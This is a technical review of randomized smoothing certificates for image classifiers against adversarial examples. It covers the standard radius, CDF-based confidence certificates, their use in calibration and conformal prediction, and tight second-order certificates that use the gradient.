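# Confidence certificates and second-order certificates for randomized smoothing: two papers from Soheil Feizi's group

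## Randomized smoothing and the standard certificate

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier into one whose prediction provably stays the same when an input changes by less than a computed distance. It is a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a neural network misclassify them. An attacker can usually do this to a correctly classified image with a change too small for a person to notice. Most early defences were heuristic, and stronger attacks later broke many of them, so some researchers turned to guarantees that hold against every attack up to a stated size.

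Such a guarantee is a certificate, and the distance up to which it holds is the certified radius, R. Distance is Euclidean (ℓ2), the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) give the example that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 or a hundred pixels by 25. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that receives a different class, and that an image an attacker has already altered can have one too. A certificate therefore does not establish that the prediction is right.

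### Hard and soft voting

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from a base classifier, usually a neural network, without needing access to the base classifier's inner workings. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many noisy copies x + ε and averages the outputs. The noise ε is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

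Under hard voting, each noisy copy casts one vote, for the class f(x + ε) that the base classifier outputs. The smoothed value of class c is its share of the votes, P[f(x + ε) = c], and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest share. Soft voting averages the network's confidence scores instead. If F_c(x + ε) is the score between 0 and 1 that the network assigns to class c, the smoothed value is the expectation E[F_c(x + ε)]. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used the soft version to search for adversarial examples, because hard votes jump between 0 and 1 and make the search ill-behaved. They still certified the hard version. Hard voting discards the confidence scores, so a noisy copy on which the network gives the top class a score of 0.51 counts as much as one on which the score is 0.99.

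The two differ little mathematically. In both, the smoothed value of a class is the average over Gaussian noise of a function h with values from 0 to 1. Under hard voting, h is always either 0 or 1. From here on, p denotes the smoothed value of the top class at x.

A larger σ adds more noise, which permits larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% ordinary accuracy with σ = 0.25, and 49% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, they certified 12% of images at radius 3.0, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

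### The certificate as a worst-case problem

Suppose one knows p exactly and nothing else about the base classifier, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. As long as the smoothed value of the top class at x + δ stays above 1/2, no other class can overtake it, since the others sum to less than 1/2. The certificate therefore comes from finding the worst-case classifier, which is the function h with the lowest average around x + δ among all functions whose average around x equals p. The real network is one of these functions, so if the worst case stays above 1/2, the real network does too.

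Cohen and colleagues solve this with an argument that Neyman and Pearson developed in 1933 for statistical tests that tell two distributions apart. The two distributions here are the noisy copies of x, with density μ₀, and the noisy copies of x + δ, with density μ₁. At any point z their ratio is

μ₁(z) / μ₀(z) = exp[ (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² ].

A vote for the top class at z adds to the average around x in proportion to μ₀(z) and to the average around x + δ in proportion to μ₁(z). The worst-case classifier minimizes the second average while keeping the first equal to p, so its votes for the top class are at points where the ratio μ₁(z)/μ₀(z) is small. If a classifier has votes at points with a high ratio but not at some points with a lower ratio, moving votes from the former to the latter while holding the average around x at p lowers the average around x + δ. Such a move is always possible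 unless the classifier votes for the top class at every point where the ratio is below some threshold and at no point where it is above.

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the perturbation δ, and it increases with that distance. A threshold on the ratio is therefore a threshold on distance along δ, so the worst-case classifier's boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to δ, with the top class on the near side and another class beyond it.

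It remains to place the plane. Write Φ for the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. Along the direction of δ the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a plane at distance t from x leaves a share Φ(t/σ) of the noisy copies on the near side. This share must equal p, which gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ brings it closer to the plane by ‖δ‖, and the share on the near side drops to

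Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Hence the standard certificate, for p above 1/2:

**R = σΦ⁻¹(p).**

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84 and R is about 0.21. R is the distance from x to the plane. If an attacker moves x that far straight toward the plane, the noise is centred on the plane and the vote splits evenly.

The same argument shows that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the flat-plane classifier has the measured p at x but a different prediction at x + δ. Given only p, the network could be this classifier. A certificate with this property is called tight. Two earlier guarantees for Gaussian smoothing, one from differential privacy and one from information theory, gave smaller radii for the same p. A tight radius can still be smaller than the true distance to the boundary.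 The two are equal if the base classifier is a flat plane between two classes, as Cohen and colleagues also prove. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so their nearest change of class lies beyond R, at a distance that cannot be determined from p alone.

Cohen and colleagues state their theorem in a slightly more general form that also uses p_B, the smoothed value of the runner-up class: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Replacing p_B by its largest possible value, 1 − p, gives back σΦ⁻¹(p), but can make the certified radius considerably smaller. With p = 0.8, p_B = 0.05 and σ = 0.25, the longer formula gives 0.31 and the shorter one gives 0.21. Most implementations still use the shorter formula because estimating every class separately adds error.

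### The same result as a bound on slope

A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the worst-case share above shows that Φ⁻¹(p) falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ, and a symmetric argument shows that it rises by at most the same amount. Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed value is therefore 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier. The prediction is safe until this quantity falls from Φ⁻¹(p) to Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, which requires moving the input by at least σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

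Two groups proved this form independently in 2019. Salman and colleagues bounded the gradient of the smoothed value. Where that value equals p, its slope is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, and the flat-plane classifier is again the extreme case. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed value has slope at most 1/σ. They also show that bounding the change in p directly gives a weaker certificate. For σ = 1, the smoothed value is √(2/π)-Lipschitz, which certifies a radius of at most about 0.63, while σΦ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

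Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, needed the result to certify saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a classification and whose entries are real numbers rather than votes. Their proof treats each value h(z) as the probability that a coin lands heads. The coin flips form a randomized hard classifier with exactly the same averages as h, so the theorem for hard votes applies. The certificate therefore covers soft voting with the same formula. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of work on Lipschitz networks, still presents the radius this way and notes that it requires only that the base classifier be measurable, a technical condition that lets the average exist.

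### Estimating p from samples

No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so in practice the certificate uses a lower bound on p computed from vote counts. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first guesses the top class from the classifier's votes on 100 noisy copies of the input. It then classifies n = 100,000 fresh copies and counts the number k of votes for that class. From k and n it computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would have probability α. The chance that the true p lies below this bound is at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. If the bound exceeds 1/2, the procedure returns σΦ⁻¹ of the bound as the radius; otherwise it abstains.

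For middling values of p, this barely reduces the radius. If 80,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound is about 0.796 and the radius at σ = 0.25 shrinks from 0.210 to 0.207. But when all n votes agree, the bound is α^(1/n), which is below 1 however large n is, so the radius has a ceiling. At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the ceiling is as follows:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
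|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.99655 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 |

A base classifier that outputs the same class everywhere is robust at every distance, but 100,000 samples certify it only to a radius of about 0.95. Using a million samples increases the certified radius by 0.14.

Soft voting does worse here because the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to yes-or-no counts, not scores. Levine and colleagues bounded their real-valued averages with Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a fixed margin set by the number of samples and the failure probability. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the one-sided margin is about 0.006. Even an average score of 1 then gives a lower bound of 0.994 and a radius of 0.63, whereas hard votes would give 0.95.

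The sampling also makes certification slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. At that rate, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that tight bounds usually take 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. They add that the network also needs to be trained on noisy images beforehand, because otherwise its votes scatter and the certificates become very small. The guarantee is also probabilistic. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic certificates, describes this as a drawback of smoothing for security-critical uses, even though practitioners usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%.

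Smoothing remains attractive because it works as a wrapper around any model, including large ones that other certification methods cannot handle and ones that a user can reach only through an API. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe the standard use, in which a user accepts a prediction at test time if the certificate covers a chosen radius and abstains otherwise. They consider even 2,000 runs per input often too much computation for deployment. In their ImageNet experiment, with that budget, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, smoothing certified 70% of inputs. Their substitute reduces the certification step to a single run and certifies 56%, but it controls only the average rate of wrong approvals over many inputs and gives no guarantee for any particular one.

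### More measurements, fewer candidates

The certificate reduces the network's 100,000 outputs to one number, p, and discards the other information in them. It must then hold for every base classifier with the same p, including ones with flat decision boundaries that look nothing like the network. Each additional measurement removes some of these classifiers from the worst-case problem. The minimum over the remaining classifiers cannot be lower, so the certified radius grows or stays the same.

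An extreme case shows how much a certificate can gain from using the individual scores. Suppose a network gives the top class a score of 0.6 on every noisy copy of x. Under soft voting p = 0.6, and at σ = 0.25 the standard radius is 0.06. This radius allows for the worst case, a classifier that scores 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. The individual scores rule out that classifier because they are all 0.6. Gaussian noise can reach every region of space, so the network's score must be 0.6 almost everywhere, and no perturbation, however large, changes the smoothed score.

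That reasoning leaves out sampling error. The additional quantity must be estimated from the same noisy copies, and its margin of error may cancel the gain. Splitting the failure probability between the two estimates accounts for the smaller part of the loss. Halving α to 0.0005 lowers the maximum certified radius for 100,000 unanimous votes only from 0.953 to 0.947. It is harder to determine how many samples the new quantity requires.

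In 2020 Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine, Tom Goldstein and Soheil Feizi, all at the University of Maryland, wrote two papers that use this idea. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* appeared on 17 September and was later presented at NeurIPS. In it, Kumar and colleagues used the distribution of the scores under noise to certify the network's confidence as well as its label. In October, in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues found that the gradient of the smoothed classifier can enlarge the certified radius, but only by a small amount. They call σΦ⁻¹(p) the first-order certificate because it rests on a bound on slope, though other authors call it zeroth-order because it uses only a value.

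## Certifying a confidence score instead of a label

A prediction can have a large certified radius even when the network's confidence in it is low. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* gives the example of a two-class network that puts 95% of the noisy copies of an input in the same class, each with very low confidence. Hard voting certifies the label to a radius of 1.64σ, but neither the label nor the radius shows how low the confidence is. In medical diagnosis, a low confidence score would be a reason to pass the case to a doctor. Kumar and colleagues therefore certify the smoothed confidence by computing a radius within which it stays above a chosen cut-off.

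### Average score and average margin

"Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing" measures confidence in two ways. The first is a class's average score over noisy copies of the input, as in soft voting. Since the scores sum to 1, a class that averages more than 1/2 must be the predicted one. With 1,000 classes, though, the leading class can easily average less than 1/2.

The second measure, the average margin, handles that case. At a noisy copy z, the margin of class i is its lead over the strongest rival,

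m_i(z) = F_i(z) − max_{j≠i} F_j(z),

which lies between −1 and 1. For any particular rival j, this is at most F_i(z) − F_j(z), because the strongest rival scores at least as much as j. The same inequality holds after averaging over the noise, so the average margin of class i is at most its lead over j in average score. If the average margin is positive, class i leads every rival and is the prediction.

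A class can have the highest average score and still have a negative average margin. Suppose class A scores 0.4 on every noisy copy, while B scores 0.6 and C scores 0 on half the copies, and the reverse on the other half. Class A has the highest average score, 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others, but its average margin is −0.2. The margin is still better than the score for certifying a label. When class i scores h, its strongest rival scores at most 1 − h, so the margin is at least 2h − 1. Certifying that the average margin stays above 0 therefore never gives a smaller radius than certifying that the average score stays above 1/2.

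### From the mean to the whole distribution

Theorem 1 of the paper uses only the mean and gives the same bound that underlies the first-order certificate. If the average score at x is at least e, then after a perturbation of length R it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − R/σ). The average therefore stays above a cut-off v as long as R is below σ(Φ⁻¹(e) − Φ⁻¹(v)). For example, an average of 0.8 stays above 0.6 up to a radius of 0.59σ. To apply the bound to margins, one first rescales them from (−1, 1) to (0, 1).

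Theorem 2 uses the distribution of the scores, which their cumulative distribution function (CDF) describes. Choose thresholds s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s_n between 0 and 1, and let p_j be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies whose score reaches s_j. Whether a score reaches s_j is a yes-or-no vote, so the hard-voting theorem applies to each threshold separately. After a perturbation of length R, the share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − R/σ). Adding up these shares, each weighted by the gap between its threshold and the one below, gives the CDF certificate:

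**average score at x + δ ≥ s₁Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − R/σ) + Σ_{j=2}^{n} (s_j − s_{j−1})Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − R/σ).**

The right-hand side falls as R grows, so a binary search finds the radius at which it meets the cut-off.

For each threshold, the worst case is a plane perpendicular to δ. Fewer copies reach a higher threshold, so its plane comes earlier along δ. Because the planes are parallel, a single staircase function can realize all of these worst cases. It starts high on the near side of x and drops one step at each plane. This function attains the bound, so the certificate is tight for the measured shares.

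A network that scores 0.9 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the other 40% has an average score of 0.7. From that average, Theorem 1 certifies that the average stays above 1/2 to a radius of 0.52σ. This radius assumes a worst-case classifier whose score drops from 1 to 0, but this network never scores below 0.4. The staircase's lower step is therefore at 0.4, and the average after a perturbation of length R is at least 0.4 + 0.5Φ(0.25 − R/σ). This bound falls to 1/2 at R = 1.09σ, about twice the radius certified from the average alone.

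### The cost of sampling

The shares p_j come from a finite sample. Kumar and colleagues bound them with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With m samples and failure probability α, the observed share above a threshold differs from the true share by at most

√( ln(2/α) / 2m )

at every threshold at once. For m = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.0062, close to the Hoeffding margin that they use for the mean.

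Their motivating example is a flat classifier like the one above, but it always scores 0.55 instead of 0.6. Its certified radius is no longer infinite once sampling error is included, because 100,000 samples establish only that at least 99.38% of copies score 0.55, and the rest might score 0. The bound is then 0.55Φ(2.50 − R/σ), which falls to 1/2 at R = 1.17σ. This radius is still about ten times the 0.11σ certified using the mean from the same samples.

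The table below shows this example and three others for a two-class network. Each cell lists the radius under exact knowledge, followed by the radius from 100,000 samples with α = 0.001. The first two certificates guarantee that the average score stays above 1/2, and the third guarantees that the majority vote does not change.

| Scores of the top class under noise | Mean | CDF | Hard votes |
|---|---|---|---|
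| 0.55 always | 0.13σ; 0.11σ | unlimited; 1.17σ | unlimited; 3.81σ |
| 1 always | unlimited; 2.52σ | unlimited; 2.50σ | unlimited; 3.81σ |
| 0.9 (60% of copies), 0.4 (40%) | 0.52σ; 0.51σ | 1.09σ; 0.92σ | 0.25σ; 0.24σ |
| 0.51 (95%), 0.01 (5%) | none | none | 1.64σ; 1.62σ |

Even if a network is certain on every noisy copy, the CDF certificate cannot certify a radius above 2.50σ, because the DKW inequality allows the same error at every threshold. When all 100,000 scores pass a threshold, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true share is above 0.9999, while the DKW lower bound is 0.9938. The advantage of DKW is that the thresholds may depend on the sample. Kumar and colleagues sort the sampled scores and place the thresholds so that equal numbers of scores fall between neighbouring thresholds. If they instead fixed 1,000 thresholds in advance and divided α among 1,000 Clopper–Pearson bounds,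 the maximum radius would rise to about 3.6σ.

### Experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested the certificates on two networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images. One was a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the other was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The tests used noise levels of 0.25 and 0.50, with 100,000 samples per image and α = 0.001.

Kumar and colleagues first plotted each image's confidence score against its hard-voting radius at σ = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, some images had high scores but small radii. On ImageNet, many had low scores but large radii, and a cluster had radii of about 0.95, the maximum the sampling allowed. They concluded that the radius gives very little information about confidence.

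The paper mainly compares certificates by certified accuracy, which here means the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with confidence guaranteed above a cut-off at a given radius. For both networks and both measures of confidence, the CDF certificate did clearly better than the one based on the mean, for instance at radius 0.25. Margins with a cut-off of 0 gave slightly higher certified accuracy than average scores, as the inequality between them implies. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the gains can only be estimated.

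A loose estimate of the mean could also explain this result. To rule this out, Kumar and colleagues gave the baseline the sample mean with no allowance for error, which is the best value any valid estimate could have. The CDF certificate still did better in most cases on CIFAR-10, the only dataset in this test. The idealized baseline does better when the sample mean is close to 1, because its radius then exceeds the 2.50σ ceiling on the CDF certificate.

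### Objections from the reviewers

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* liked the CDF certificate but saw little new in certifying averaged scores. Salman and colleagues had already studied soft voting, and Theorem 1 follows directly from their slope bound. The final version cites their work and includes that derivation as an alternative proof for σ = 1. The reviewer added that a lemma by Levine and colleagues covers every other σ. Theorem 2, the CDF certificate, is still new, and the meta-review records a consensus that using the full distribution was interesting enough to publish.

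The same reviewer thought the plot of score against radius did show a correlation, but neither side gave a correlation coefficient. The submitted draft had only the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the ImageNet results were added after several reviewers asked for them. The outliers show that a large radius can go with a low score, which is enough to motivate a separate certificate. The broader claim that score and radius hardly correlate is less secure, and later work gives reason to doubt it.

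Neural networks are also poorly calibrated. In a calibrated network, 80% of the predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. Kumar and colleagues concede that their method does not guarantee calibration. It certifies that the confidence score stays above a cut-off, but whether that score reflects the chance of being right depends on the network.

The reviewer also asked for a comparison with hard voting. The experiments only compare two certificates for soft voting, so they give no reason to prefer soft voting over hard voting. The final version still lacks this comparison. The table above shows why neither method is always better. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, hard voting ignores the size of the lead in 60% of the copies and certifies less than a quarter of the CDF radius. With scores of 0.51 and 0.01, hard voting certifies 1.64σ, but the average score is 0.485, so soft voting predicts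 the other class.

When the certificates are estimated from samples, hard voting certifies a larger radius if the network is confident and consistent. Unanimous votes certify a radius of 3.81σ, while the CDF certificate gives at most 2.50σ. Hard voting is also the better choice for the flat classifier that motivated the CDF certificate, if the user needs only the label. The CDF certificate is useful when the user needs the confidence score as well, or when the scores vary but rarely fall very low.

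### Certified calibration

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker can make a network's calibration much worse without changing any predicted label, and therefore without changing its accuracy. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, an attack that lowered confidence in the true class raised the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.70% to 47.23%.

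Their defence starts from Kumar and colleagues' bounds on each image's confidence. It needs both lower and upper bounds. Theorems 1 and 2 provide both, but the original experiments did not use the upper bounds. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, is the mean squared difference between each prediction's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score is worst when the attacker lowers the confidence of every correct prediction to its lower bound and raises that of every wrong prediction to its upper bound.

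The calibration error is harder to bound because it is computed by grouping predictions into bins by confidence, and an attacker can move predictions from one bin to another. Emde and colleagues write finding the worst case as an optimization problem and solve it approximately, so their figures are estimates rather than proven bounds.

In their training experiments they used the CDF certificate, which they call "significantly tighter" than the one based on the mean. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, the estimated worst-case calibration error was 56.36% with ordinary adversarial training and 47.08% with training against attacks on calibration. At radius 0.05 the error fell from 10.90% to 9.97%, and on ImageNet the training made little difference. A confidence score has little practical meaning when its error is near 50%, so for now these guarantees are informative only at small radii.

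### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction does not need calibrated scores. It returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The user runs the network on held-out labelled images and finds the threshold q that 90% of the true labels' scores meet or exceed. For a new image, the set contains every label that scores at least q. The guarantee holds on average over images, provided the new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A worse network produces larger sets, but they still contain the true label with the chosen probability.

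An attacker can break the guarantee by pushing the true label's score below q. Robust conformal prediction prevents this by smoothing the scores and lowering q by as much as an attack could reduce them. A tighter bound on that reduction gives smaller prediction sets. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) replaced the mean-based bound of an earlier method with the CDF certificate. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 samples per image and an allowance for sampling error, the earlier method's sets grew to almost all ten classes at large radii, while theirs stayed small. They note that imposing the mean and CDF constraints together could tighten the bound further. An exact CDF already determines the mean, so any gain comes from evaluating the CDF at only finitely many thresholds.

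A year later, two of the three, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), dropped the CDF in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*. They rate a label by the share of noisy copies on which its score reaches a single threshold τ. In their image experiments, they require a share of 60% and set τ using the held-out images. To make the sets robust to perturbations of length r, they lower the required share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ), which is 23% at r = σ. The same lowered share applies to every image and label, whereas the CDF method needs a separate bound for each held-out image. The CDF method also needs scores with a limited range, so it can't use a network's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities.

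The main reason for the change was sampling error. A share is a count, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. With only 2,000 samples and α = 0.001, the DKW margin grows to 0.044 and the ceiling on the CDF radius falls to 1.7σ, against 2.7σ for unanimous votes. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 samples, σ = 0.25 and 90% coverage:

| Radius | Average set size, CDF | Average set size, single threshold |
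|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.05 | 1.84 |
| 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 |

On ImageNet at the same coverage, the CDF method returned every label. Without the allowance for sampling error, the two methods gave similar sets on ImageNet, so the difference there came from estimation, not from the CDF bound itself. The single threshold also works with about 150 samples per image on CIFAR-10.

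Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced this to one noisy copy per image. They apply the certificate to the coverage probability of the whole procedure. For example, calibrating for 96.3% coverage on noisy images without an attack keeps 90% coverage against perturbations of length σ/2. The sets are about as large as those the single-threshold method produces with 70 to 110 samples. But the guarantee holds only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it.

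In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues brought the idea back to ordinary classification with proxy certificates, which replace the full certification procedure with a single run of the network. They run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, then look for a confidence threshold that images failing the certificate seldom exceed. At test time, they approve a prediction if the network's score on one noisy copy exceeds the threshold. Finding the label still takes 50 runs, for a total of 51. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, wrong approvals made up 2.29% of inputs, within the permitted 5%. The method weakens quickly as the radius grows. At radius 0.5, it approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for full smoothing.

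These results are also relevant to the disputed correlation between confidence and radius. At radius 0.14, the full certificate rejected 30% of the images. A proxy unrelated to the certificate could therefore approve at most a sixth of all images if no more than 5% of all images could be approved by the proxy but rejected by the certificate. The confidence threshold approved 56% under the same limit. At least for this network, with σ = 0.5, confidence is a useful guide to whether smoothing will certify an image, much as the NeurIPS reviewer suspected.

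## Adding the gradient: the second-order certificate and its limit

The CDF certificate depends on how high the scores are, but not on where the noisy copies lie. Under hard voting every score is 0 or 1, so the distribution of scores adds nothing to p. Any further information has to come from the positions of the failures, the noisy copies that do not vote for the top class. The gradient of the smoothed value is one summary of those positions. For Gaussian noise it is

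∇p = E[ε h(x + ε)] / σ²,

which averages the noise vectors after weighting each by its vote. If most failures lie on one side of x, the gradient is long and points away from them. If failures on opposite sides offset each other, it is short.

### From slope to curvature

The idea of using the gradient came from certificates for ordinary networks without smoothing. Suppose the top class leads a rival by f(x). A Lipschitz bound on this lead must cover the steepest slope anywhere, even if the network is nearly flat at x. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, bounded the curvature instead, which is the rate at which the slope can change. If the curvature never exceeds K, the lead at distance r is at least

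f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖r − Kr²/2,

so a small gradient at x allows a larger radius.

Their own certificate uses the curvature bound to search for the nearest point where the lead is zero. That search is hard in general, but the bound makes a relaxed version convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently. If the solution falls on the decision boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this happened for 44% of test images with a two-layer network and 20% with a four-layer one, both trained with a penalty on curvature. At radius 1.58, the two-layer network reached a certified accuracy of 69.79%, compared with 44.96% for the best competing method.

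The certificate weakens as networks get deeper, because Singla and Feizi bound the curvature by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices layer by layer, and the product soon far exceeds the true curvature. Without the training penalty, the average certified radius was 0.485 for two layers, 0.069 for three and 0.005 for four. An existing method based on slopes still gave 0.195 for four layers. With the penalty, the second-order certificate's average radius stayed near 1 even for four layers.

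They also proved that smoothing with Gaussian noise is enough to bound curvature. The second derivative of the smoothed value in any direction is at most 2φ(1)/σ², or about 0.48/σ², however deep the base classifier is. Putting K = 0.48/σ² and f = p − 1/2 into the expression above gives a valid but weak certificate, with a radius of only 1.44σ even when p = 1 and the gradient is zero. In *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, Levine and colleagues looked for the largest radius that p and the gradient can guarantee.

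### The theorem

Theorem 1 of their paper holds for every base classifier with values between 0 and 1. After a perturbation of length R, the smoothed value of the top class is at least

**Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p) − R/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − R/σ),**

where a is the solution of

**φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p)) = −σ‖∇p‖.**

The number a is the share of noisy copies that, in the worst case, fail on the side of x facing away from the attack. The left side of the second equation rises with a, so the equation has only one solution, which a computer finds quickly. The first expression falls as R grows, and the second-order certificate is the R at which it reaches 1/2. When a = 0, the second term vanishes, leaving the standard bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ).

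### Why the worst case is a slab

The proof follows the same plan as the one for the standard certificate, with one more constraint. Suppose the attacker moves x by a distance R in some direction. Only positions along that direction matter, so one can average the base classifier over all the others. This leaves a function g(u) with values from 0 to 1, where u is the distance from x toward the attack, in units of σ. Under the standard normal distribution, two things are known about g:

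- The average of g(u) is p.
- The average of u·g(u) is σ times the slope of the smoothed value in the attack direction. This slope is never below −‖∇p‖.

The attacker wants g to have the lowest possible average after the move. In these units, the ratio of the two noise densities from the standard proof, called the likelihood ratio, is

exp( uR/σ − R²/(2σ²) ).

The objective and both constraints are linear in g, so Lagrange multipliers reduce the problem to a comparison at each position: the worst g is 1 where the likelihood ratio lies below some line λ₁ + λ₂u, and 0 where it lies above. The ratio is exponential in u, so it can lie below the line only on a single interval. The worst-case classifier therefore returns the top class between two parallel planes and another class outside them. For the standard certificate the line is horizontal, so the interval is unbounded on one side and the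 slab becomes a half-space.

The two planes lie at u = Φ⁻¹(a) and u = Φ⁻¹(a + p). Integrating u over the slab gives the left side of the second equation in the theorem, and the share of noise inside the slab after the move gives the first expression. A steeper downward slope reduces a and lowers the bound, so the attacker's best direction is down the gradient. The radius can therefore be computed from the gradient's length without knowing its direction. The bound is tight because the slab is itself a possible base classifier.

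In the printed proof, Levine and colleagues omit a factor of R/σ from the exponent of the likelihood ratio. With y = Φ(u), they write the exponent as Φ⁻¹(y) − R²/(2σ²), but it should be (R/σ)Φ⁻¹(y) − R²/(2σ²). The theorem still holds. The proof relies only on the ratio increasing with y and crossing a straight line in u at most twice, both of which remain true with the factor restored, and the final formulas come from integrating the normal density over the slab directly.

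### From the steepest gradient to none

When the gradient has its maximum length, φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, a is 0 and the second-order certificate equals the standard one. For p = 0.8, that length is 0.28/σ and the radius is 0.84σ.

With a shorter gradient, the flat-plane classifier no longer fits the measurements, and some failures must lie behind x. If the gradient in the example is half its maximum, then in the worst case 15.4% of the copies fail beyond a plane 1.02σ ahead of x and 4.6% fail beyond a plane 1.68σ behind it. The radius grows to 1.01σ.

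When the gradient is zero, each of the two failure regions contains 10% of the copies, and both planes are 1.28σ from x. The radius is slightly smaller, at 1.27σ, because some of the noise still reaches the region behind x, so the vote falls to 1/2 just before the attacker reaches the plane ahead.

| p | Radius without gradient information | Radius with a known zero gradient | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
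| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ | 169% |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ | 51% |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ | 11% |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 3.29σ | 6% |

These are the largest possible gains, since any nonzero gradient gives a smaller one. They are large relative to the standard radius only where that radius is small. For example, at p = 0.51, a zero gradient raises the radius from 0.03σ to 0.22σ.

A zero gradient adds little to the radius when p is near 1, because it only forces the failures to split between two opposite sides of x, not to surround it. An attacker moving toward one side then faces only half the failures, so the radius is close to the standard one for a failure share of (1 − p)/2. Halving the tail of a normal distribution moves its edge outward by only about 0.69/Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations, which shrinks as p approaches 1.

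The classifier would be much more robust if the failures surrounded x, but p and the gradient aren't enough to establish that they do. Suppose a base classifier for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, votes for the top class only inside a ball centred on x. If the ball is just large enough to make p = 0.8, the gradient is zero by symmetry, and an attacker has to move x about 8σ to lower the top class's probability to 1/2. The second-order certificate still gives a radius of only 1.27σ, because a classifier that votes for the top class only inside a slab could have the same p and gradient.

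Levine and colleagues illustrated the effect on the Swiss Roll, a two-dimensional dataset in which one class partly surrounds the other. They used 100 million noisy copies per point to keep sampling error small. Most radii hardly grew, in many places because the standard certificates of the two classes already nearly touched along the decision boundary. The visible gains were for points near the middle of the surrounded class, where the smoothed value peaks and the gradient is small.

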